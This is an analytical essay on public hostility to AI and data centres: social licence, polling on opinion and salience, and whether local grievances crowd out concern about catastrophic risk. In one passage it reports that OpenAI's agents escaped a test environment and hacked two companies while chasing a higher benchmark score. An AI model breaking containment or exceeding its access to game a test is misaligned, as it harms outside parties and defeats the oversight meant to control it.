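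### How far the comparison with mining holds

Data centres fit the mining framework well because they have neighbours, need permits, and require their owners to commit huge sums to one place. In *Why social license is now a strategic risk for data centers*, the consultancy Control Risks reports that social licence is now the first item on the agenda when it meets developers, from Houston to Sydney, and compares the scrutiny to what mining and energy firms face. *The $1TN Problem* (Kaplan, Faddoul and colleagues, 2026), also by consultants, calls social licence a critical factor in how long projects take.

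A mining company has to dig where the ore is, while a data centre can go wherever there is enough land and power, so its builder can leave more easily. But the neighbours also have less to lose if it does. Garimella points out that a huge campus may employ only a few hundred technicians and guards once construction ends, so no local group depends on it. The pulp mills' company towns, by contrast, depended on the mills.

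He also thinks compensation works badly here. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose reporting he draws on, found that residents disbelieved corporate promises and that larger cash offers made them more suspicious. In August, Fortune (2026) described a survey of 1,566 voters in which three in four either chose no company or were unsure when asked which one they trusted to run a data centre responsibly. In the terms of Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid, these companies lack credibility, so even a generous offer may not buy acceptance.

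The public has much less power to withhold consent from frontier models than a town has to refuse a data center. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could affect anybody, including people who have never used AI and people in countries with no say over American companies, and they have no permit to refuse. The billion or more people who use AI get some benefit from it every day, while the severe risks lie mostly in the future, so many of them might happily license a dangerous product. A town can ask for a quieter cooling system, but few members of the public know enough to make the equivalent request for a model, such as an independent test of whether it can evade human control.

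In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This was something like the discovery of dioxin near the pulp mills, in that it gave the public an event and a culprit. But no community had been flooded or poisoned, and ordinary people had nothing obvious to refuse. The quickest visible effect was inside the industry, where the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Sam Altman said, according to Axios.

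### Five versions of a licence for AI

Writers who apply the idea to AI disagree about who grants the licence, and about what it covers.

The BCG consultants, Candelon and colleagues, had in mind businesses that use AI, such as a firm that screens job applicants. They define the licence as a common perception that a company has the right to use AI for specific purposes in its markets. It requires *responsibility*, meaning fair and transparent algorithms, *benefit*, meaning that people think the gains outweigh the drawbacks, and a *social contract*, meaning that people trust the company to be accountable. Their examples are persuasive for single applications. After a public outcry in August 2020, the British government told universities to ignore exam grades that an algorithm had helped assign. The consultants want companies to consult groups that include employees, consumers and shareholders,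 but a person harmed by someone else's use of a model might be none of these.

By 2026 the discussion had moved to data centres. In their World Economic Forum article *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes call communities "stakeholders with leverage." They want companies to offer stable electricity prices, careful use of water, jobs and better local infrastructure, and they cite Nordic schemes that heat homes with waste heat from data centres. These conditions would not limit which models a company could train.

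*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, tries to connect two crises of legitimacy. One is procedural, because companies consult host communities without giving them influence. The other is structural, because a few firms control the most capable models. For communities, it proposes *community benefit agreements*, which are enforceable contracts between a developer and local groups. For frontier models, it proposes shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before release and independent audits, all of which could constrain companies in ways that matter for safety.

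IHRB argues that trust built locally will strengthen the legitimacy that international standards need. This may be true, but that trust doesn't give a county council any influence over an audit in San Francisco. A town could try to write a safety condition into its benefit agreement, but IHRB suggests using these agreements for environmental protection, infrastructure and local jobs.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) focuses on who has the right to make the rules. He separates legitimacy, the public's belief that someone exercises power rightfully, from alignment, which concerns whether systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore provoke a legitimacy crisis. He proposes three principles in response. *Integration* means making the rules for AI in institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures.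 *Familiarity* means explaining the rules in forms people know how to use. *Contestation* means letting people challenge a decision and get an impartial review and a remedy.

Abiri's distinction also applies in reverse, since a public could accept an unsafe AI. He cites a study in which the outward forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, and he warns of "legitimacy-washing", where procedures look good but constrain nobody. Contestation works much better for a refused loan than for a catastrophe, because the worst outcomes may leave nobody to compensate. For severe risks, integration matters more, since it puts the rules in place beforehand.

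Garimella describes a loop in which companies need more data centres to deliver the benefits they promise, public consent to build the data centres, and visible benefits to win that consent. If he is right, the way out is a product that ordinary people find life-changing. In *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news), Sun suggests that even this might fail. She defines AI populism as the view that AI is an elite political project to be resisted, and says its adherents don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them. Either way, the loop rewards companies for making useful models, which can also be dangerous.

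### Three ways hostility might work without a refusal

Public anger could also change what companies do without anyone refusing them a permit or a vote. One hopeful theory has three mechanisms.

The first is *cultural permission*. People with leverage, such as employees, journalists and prosecutors, find it easier to act when they expect public approval. In the early 1900s, for example, many Americans resented the great industrial trusts and were eager to read reporters' attacks on them, and these stories helped Theodore Roosevelt break the trusts up. The essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* goes further, arguing that moral stigma on AI researchers, companies and funders could slow AI more than a formal moratorium.

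*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,134 initial signatories all came from AI companies and included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for a pause now.

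There is little evidence that public hostility helped. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) notes that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach. The signatories' comments in akrolsmir's saved copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), are mostly about the speed of progress, competition between companies and loss of control. The permission that mattered seems to have come from colleagues and employers. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the labs, in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI helped to shape its wording, though 267 signatories still stayed anonymous.

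Public hostility to AI may even have been a burden to the letter. According to thezvi, some opponents tried to discredit it by equating support for it with joining the "anti-datacenter crowd." This fits a common objection to relying on public anger, that crude attacks on AI, especially on AI art, could annoy onlookers into siding with people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, though few people seem to have done so. A more serious problem is that many of AI's critics think superintelligence is a marketing story, which makes them poor allies for anyone trying to regulate it. People in China also view AI much more favorably than Americans do, so "AI is bad" would be a weak basis for the international effort that the signatories want.

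The second mechanism is *corporate lip service*, in which companies say what the public wants to hear, and activists, investors and regulators then use those words against them. BP rebranded itself as "Beyond Petroleum" and remained an oil company, but its critics could quote the slogan back at it. The usual objection is that such talk calms the public and removes the pressure for real change.

On 16 November 2026, nearly two weeks after the midterm elections, Altman said that Silicon Valley's pitch to the world about AI had missed the mark, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026). This is the predicted lip service, but it concedes only that the industry sold AI badly. He had made a more useful concession in July, after the breach, when he said the industry may have to pace development. Companies likewise responded to complaints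 about electricity with pledges that could be checked. Lip service could therefore help with safety if the public complained about safety, though a company might still prefer to improve its slogans.

The third mechanism is *regulatory friction*. Public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them. It can influence companies even when a particular measure fails, because they learn that some official may build a career on opposing them. They might then spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

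The Wake County case supports the first half of this argument. Natelli gave up after a delay, without waiting for officials to reject it. SpaceX's prospectus also suggests that a company can fear restrictions before any exist. But the friction in Wake County affected a property developer, which had no model to make safer, and some of the AI industry's richest figures have responded to political risk by trying to influence politics. The investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly gave Leading the Future $50 million each. Friction can also move work out of public view. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, warned that rules covering only public models could drive the most advanced capabilities into private systems beyond independent scrutiny.

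## Measuring how hostile people are and how much they care

A politician deciding whether to oppose an AI company will want to know if voters would approve. Polls can help, but they measure several things that people often confuse. *Direction* is which side people take. *Intensity* is how strongly they feel. *Salience* is how important the issue is to them compared with others. *Behaviour* is what they do, such as using a chatbot, signing a petition or boycotting a company.

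Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to AI regulation and deeply concerned about children. She also regularly uses AI to create assignments (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). She would count as a customer in usage data and as a critic in a poll on regulation, but neither measure would show whether AI could change her vote.

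### Which side people take

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of those interviewed, 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. The share who said it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

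The result barely changes when people can say they don't know. Pew had asked a similar question in February with "not sure" as an option, and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% answered too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The extra option seems to have drawn almost entirely from people who would otherwise have answered about right or too slowly. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher, told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions, so a poll without that option can make opinion look firmer than it is.

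Answers to questions about whether AI is good or bad depend much more on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys. It uses only *probability samples*, in which the pollster picks people at random. Many online polls instead let anyone sign up, which can make the results very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew got 3% with a random sample.

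In the results table, Gallup's negative figure comes from Semafor, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures come from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

| Survey in 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good, with an answer in between | nearly 40% | 9% |
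| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June and July | 1,320 | Effect on the country over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The negative side is ahead in all five. Quinnipiac repeated its question in September and got almost the same answer, 53% to 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

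The direction of public opinion alone can't explain why the backlash grew when it did. Pew has asked Americans nearly every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows one big jump. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The revolt against data centres came later, while this share was stable, so something else must have changed. Perhaps people who already disliked AI now had a nearby building they could oppose.

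Gallup's numbers moved differently from Pew's. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, which Gallup (2026) described as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. The shift was especially large among young adults, nearly half of whom now see more harm than good. So opinion may have worsened recently in ways that Pew's question doesn't pick up.

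### Nine percent or thirty-four percent

Pew's and Quinnipiac's results seem to conflict on how many Americans like AI. 9% were positive in Pew's survey, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's.

Pew's middle answer is the most obvious reason its results differ from Quinnipiac's, but it can't be the only one. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while Quinnipiac offered no such answer. If Pew had left it out too, matching Quinnipiac's March result of 55% to 34% would require 25 of those 37 points to move to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side, with 9 points giving no opinion. It's hard to believe that people with evenly mixed feelings would favour AI by eight to one.

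Gallup's survey helps because it asked about harm and good, as Quinnipiac's did, and offered a middle answer, as Pew's did.

- Between Gallup and Quinnipiac, the main change is that the middle answer disappears. The positive share rises from 9% to 34%, and the negative share from nearly 40% to 55%. The people in the middle would have to split about 25 to 16 in favour of AI, which is much more believable.
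- Between Gallup and Pew, the main change is from a judgement about harm to a feeling of concern. The positive share stays at 9%, but the negative share rises from nearly 40% to 52%. Presumably some people are worried about AI without having concluded that it does more harm than good.

So wording can account for most of the gap between 9% and 34%, and the similarity of the negative figures, 52% and 55%, is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure is high because concern is easy to admit to, and Quinnipiac's is high because people with mixed views had to pick a side. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and asked about their own daily lives, while Pew and Gallup used randomly recruited panels.

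The 9% is the figure to use for a company that wants to know how many people would defend it, but the 34% is more relevant to a campaign facing a yes-or-no ballot measure, where voters can't choose "both".

### How strongly they feel

A poll that asks only whether people think AI is good or bad counts mild unease and dread as the same answer. When people can also say how strongly they feel, AI's critics look even stronger. The Ipsos respondents who called AI extremely bad for society outnumbered those who called it extremely good by more than eight to one.

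Britain shows the same pattern. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults, which the research group Diffusion ran with data collected by the pollster YouGov. Of those surveyed, 69% were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI, including 38% who were "much more" concerned. Another 19% were more excited than concerned, including 6% who were "much more" excited.

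In the United States, the parties differ more in the intensity of their concern about AI than in its direction. Pew found similar shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (49%) more concerned than excited. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Leicht, who feared that a populist campaign would politicise AI safety, might be more worried by this gap than reassured by headlines about bipartisan concern.

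Measures of intensity have their own weakness, because respondents can express strong concern without having to act on it. Stone's survey asked about fourteen possible effects of AI, and 51% of respondents were "extremely" concerned about faked photographs and videos, 32% that AI could take control of nuclear weapons, 30% that it could create bioweapons, and 22% that it would raise energy or water bills. From these answers alone, a campaigner might conclude that more British people would protest over catastrophe than over electricity prices.

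But Stone also asked how likely people thought each outcome was. People feared nuclear and biological dangers, among others, but thought they were unlikely. They feared and expected the loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid workers and the manipulation of financial markets. People are probably less likely to go to a weeknight meeting about a danger that seems remote.

### Has fear of losing control grown?

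Two sources disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI is falling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that it was holding steady at around 60%. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which surveys opinion on AI. According to a 2026 forum post, Seismic's surveys show a fall from 67% to 36%.

Trippenbach and colleagues support their figure with two surveys. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published one in 2023. Seismic ran the other in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The two surveys can't establish that concern held steady, because the organisations, dates and countries all differ, and a change in the wording of the question could mask a real change in opinion.

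A change of question could also produce a fall of about 31 points. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported another poll that month, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But in June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll in which only 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was *likely*. Moving from "concerned" to "likely" lowered the figure by more than 40 points. So the drop from 67% to 36% most likely came from the two surveys asking different things.

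Even "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might say "not very concerned" because it's improbable, or "very concerned" because it would be terrible.

The best evidence on the trend comes from polls that repeat one question. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and the share was 43%. It was 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults with nearly the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

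YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

American concern about extinction fell for more than a year and then recovered, with liberals ending well above where they started and conservatives at about the same level. People sign up to YouGov's panel, so each percentage may be off, but the changes should be more reliable because YouGov used similar methods each time. The series is about extinction, though, and someone could expect people to lose control of AI without expecting everyone to die. Quinnipiac also found that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%), and safety-focused governance covers both risks.

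Public opinion of AI is hard to measure partly because it has not been tracked properly. For *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, but they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. They also found that simple differences in terminology could produce vastly different answers.

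### How AI ranks against other issues

People can hold a strong opinion for years without acting or voting on it, and politicians know this. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public doesn't rank an issue highly. Specialists shaped California's SB 53 in much the same way.

Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Those who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

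There are at least two possible explanations for this. Some people may not mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, in which case the 27% is of little use to a campaigner. Others may mean it but feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If most people are like him, a campaign with a believable plan could make the issue much more salient. The poll can't distinguish between these two groups.

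Seismic's five-country survey in 2025 also found AI low on the list. People ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Headlines often treat questions that don't measure salience as if they did. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy. Respondents didn't have to rank these issues, so they could call all of them important. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, the headline result in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). These figures suggest that a legislator could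 safely vote for such a rule, but not that many voters would punish one who ignored it.

Salience figures can mislead too. Jain's 6% may be out of date, because the poll came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment, and before a wave of warnings about rogue agents in September. A national average also doesn't show where the issue is urgent, such as in a county whose planning board is considering a 250-megawatt proposal.

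The lists of issues may also separate AI too sharply from other concerns. Stone argues that British voters encounter AI through things they already care about, such as the cost of living, health care and jobs. In his survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A voter who blames AI for unemployment and names "jobs" as the top issue isn't counted as naming AI. Politicians therefore face more anger about AI than the 6% suggests, but much of it is about something other than the concerns of people who want rules on frontier models.

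### Why people use what they distrust

*Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 49% of Americans used chatbots at least occasionally in Pew's 2026 research, up from 33% in 2024. The 16% in the title are those who expected AI to have a positive effect on society. An executive might take the 49% as proof that the hostility is only talk.

People judge their own lives and society separately, which is one reason someone can find a chatbot useful and still think the technology is bad for the country. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% expected AI and robotics to eliminate more jobs than they created, while only 14% were worried about their current job.

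That can't be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and 53% still expected more harm than good. Some of these people presumably use AI because their employer or school expects it.

Using AI doesn't reliably make people more relaxed about it, either. In Stone's survey, 31% of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI's future, compared with 11% of those who hadn't. But an earlier American poll by YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything. Perhaps people who use AI a lot take its power more seriously, and so have both higher hopes and greater fears for it.

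A similar pattern appears between countries. Gallup polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This doesn't show that using AI makes a country's people fearful, because wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. Within Britain, AI users were more excited than non-users.

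Even among worried countries, Americans stand out for their pessimism about AI, and the polling firm Ipsos lists them near the top in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Ipsos also found that most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

### A loud minority?

Some of the most quoted evidence of hostility comes from people who chose to respond to a consultation. When the British government consulted on copyright and AI, it received 11,514 responses. Of those who used its online form, 88% wanted AI companies to license creative work in every case, and 3% backed the government's preferred policy. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) compares this with a survey by the software company Adobe, which sells AI tools, in which 86% of 16,000 creators already used generative AI. It treats both figures as true. But because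 respondents to the consultation chose to take part, the 88% doesn't measure what creative workers in general think, let alone the public.

Surveys of random samples show that the backlash extends beyond a small, noisy group, which the evidence above could not show by itself. Negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all five of the surveys that Roser compared.

Survey evidence also suggests that acceptance of AI fell among the general public in Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, matching both samples to the population. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision they asked about. The proportion of respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving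 decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

The study covers only one country and ends in August 2023. It has no comparison group that never heard of ChatGPT, so it can't prove that the AI boom caused the change. And 30% is still a minority. But the people who became less accepting were ordinary survey respondents, so organised campaigners alone can't account for the fall.

The claim about a loud minority is more accurate if it refers to how many people act on their views. Only 6% of American voters put AI in their top two issues, and the share who go to hearings must be smaller still. Such low involvement is normal in politics, and the majority who stay quiet don't seem to love AI. Stone found that British people who favoured regulation were more likely to vote and be politically active than those who didn't.

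The few people who are active on the issue may still want something different from most of the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development without stopping it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

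## Testing whether everyday grievances crowd out fear of catastrophe

Masley fears that attention given to data centres will be unavailable when someone proposes rules for frontier models. Such crowding out depends on something being scarce, which could be people's capacity for worry, news coverage, legislators' attention or advocacy funding. Any of these could run short without the others. A woman who spends a year fighting a data centre in her county may worry less about rogue AI. Her local newspaper may cover the fight and skip a story about an AI company's safety record. Her state senator may vote for a moratorium and consider AI dealt with for the session. A safety group may hire an organiser for her county with money that would have paid a lawyer to draft a testing bill.

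| Where crowding out could happen | What is scarce | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's mind | Worry | People who learn about local harms become less worried about catastrophe than people who don't |
| The news | Space and readers' attention | Coverage of frontier risks falls as coverage of data centres rises, while total coverage of AI stays the same |
| A legislature's agenda | Committee time and members' interest | Legislators pass a data-centre bill and then drop a frontier bill they would otherwise have passed |
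| Campaigners' budgets | Money, staff and reputation | Groups move resources from frontier rules to local harms, and their total doesn't grow |

Psychologists call the limit on how much an individual can worry the *finite pool of worry*. Elke Weber, who applied the idea to climate change, argued that people who start to worry more about one risk may worry less about others.

The usual theory of news attention is the *issue-attention cycle*, which the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 with pollution as his main example. A problem goes unnoticed for years until an event alarms the public, who at first expect a quick solution. Then people learn what the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs thought this happened mostly to problems that don't hurt the majority directly, which fits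 data centres, since most Americans don't live next to one. He also noted that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the alarm can outlive it. If anger about AI peaks soon, the bodies that survive could be ones that regulate water and electricity.

Political scientists, notably Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, argue that governments can deal with only a few issues at a time and neglect most problems until attention suddenly shifts to them. But a legislature's limited *agenda capacity* doesn't force two AI bills to compete with each other. They may share a sponsor and a hearing, and displace a bill on another subject, such as farm subsidies.

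### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

The best experimental evidence on worry comes from a test of the opposite concern, raised by critics who argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

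The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with their opening lines, or to read nothing. One group saw only stories about existential threats, another only stories about immediate dangers, and another only stories about AI's benefits. To keep the writing style the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

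The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in the February study and 0.25 in June. If people had a limited amount of worry, concern about immediate harms should have fallen, but ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June. The June increase in those ratings could be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

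One result did point towards distraction. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger June study found a small change in the other direction, and its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

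So a few alarming headlines don't seem to leave people with less worry for other harms. But participants could rate every harm highly without giving anything up, and reading five headlines once is very different from living through a year of planning hearings. The experiment also can't show what editors or legislators would do, a gap that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence on distraction.

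### The experiment nobody seems to have published

Whether the backlash crowds out safety depends on whether people become less concerned about catastrophe when they hear about AI's effects on water, jobs or electricity bills. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing this. Their participants who read only headlines about immediate dangers also rated existential ones, but the article gives no figure for how the headlines changed those ratings. Their data and code are public, so someone could probably calculate the effect without recruiting new participants.

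Until someone tests this directly, one might expect that reading about job losses doesn't reduce worry about extinction, since the published result found that reading about extinction doesn't reduce worry about everyday harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that people should assume one worry about AI doesn't distract from another unless someone shows that it does. In economics, two goods are complements if wanting one makes you want more of the other. The February results fit that description, since the extinction headlines also made AI look more capable of everyday harm.

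There are two reasons for caution. Concern about immediate harms started higher and was probably harder to shift. Many people fear extinction without expecting it, so their fear might be easier to displace.

The other reason is that everyday grievances could weaken fear of catastrophe even if people's capacity for worry is not limited. Masley divides critics who think AI is dangerous into those who think it is very capable and those who think it is stupid. In his experience, people who believe that each prompt does terrible environmental damage often also insist that AI is useless. It is hard to believe that a prompt wastes a shocking amount of water and also that it does something powerful. Someone persuaded that AI is useless would have no reason to fear that it will escape human control.

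A good test would therefore need a group that reads about data centres and water. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on "immediate risks" may not have resembled such stories. The test would also need to make people choose between subjects, for instance by letting each person send their senator one letter on one of several subjects. It should test them again weeks later.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory counts against the idea that everyday grievances crowd out fear of catastrophe. YouGov's repeated polling found that Americans' concern about AI ending humanity rose after late 2024, while local opposition to data centres was spreading. If local anger reduced concern about extinction, that concern should have fallen. But both could have risen for a shared reason, such as the spread of more capable AI, so the polling only rules out a strong version of the theory.

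### Newspapers, legislatures and budgets

The most relevant evidence on the news is search data. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, a 2023 statement on extinction risk by leading scientists and executives, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A story about a present harm thus seems to have raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction did. However, the searchers were probably thinking of rules for chatbots and children, and the timing doesn't prove that the story caused the searches.

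To show crowding out, a researcher would have to count articles about frontier risks and data centres over several years, and also know what editors would otherwise have printed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms. This is again the reverse complaint, that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms.

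The legislative evidence consists of a few cases, and most show little competition between everyday grievances and fear of catastrophe. New York enacted its frontier safety law before it had a moratorium. Illinois enacted a law on frontier developers in July 2026, amid widespread opposition to data centres. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed months of extinction warnings, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. The Bletchley summit a few days later was narrower. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said other international processes were better suited to everyday harms.

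Legislators could still run out of patience in a particular session. For example, a dispute about copyright could delay a safety bill packaged with copyright provisions. But nobody can observe the frontier bill that a legislator would have written without data-centre protests, so the cases can only suggest an answer.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had directed $336 million to safety research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on present harms, offers this as a sign of where resources go. The funding crowded out work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there. In 2021, a different donor, the Ford Foundation, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In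 August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

The same is probably true in reverse, since most neighbours who raise money to fight a data centre were not donating to safety groups before. But the groups that campaign on AI safety are small, so when their staff work on another issue, they have noticeably less time for AI. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, said in a funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund that it had raised around $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animal rights combined.

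Masley thinks AI safety groups could damage their reputations by spreading false claims about data centres' water use. He says he knows of none that do, and he wants it to stay that way. Safety campaigners already ask people to believe extraordinary things about future AI. If they were caught exaggerating about something as simple as water, he argues, nobody would have a reason to trust them on the rest.

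### What makes people act

People can worry about both human extinction and higher electricity bills from AI, but they have limited time to act on these worries, so researchers have tried to find out which AI harms make people willing to act.

Social Change Lab ran the largest British test in March 2026, a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 adults. Participants read about AI harms, then the researchers measured their willingness to act and combined the results into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

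If the researchers set the best-performing harm at 100, the scores rank the harms but give little information about the absolute size of their effects, and a modest difference in behaviour could look enormous. A score of 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it. In its Manifund proposal, the group also admitted that messages that work in an experiment may fail in the real world.

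Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, forces people to choose, so it avoids the weakness of surveys in which respondents can rate everything as very important.

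On average, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The ranking roughly matches Social Change Lab's, although Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme.

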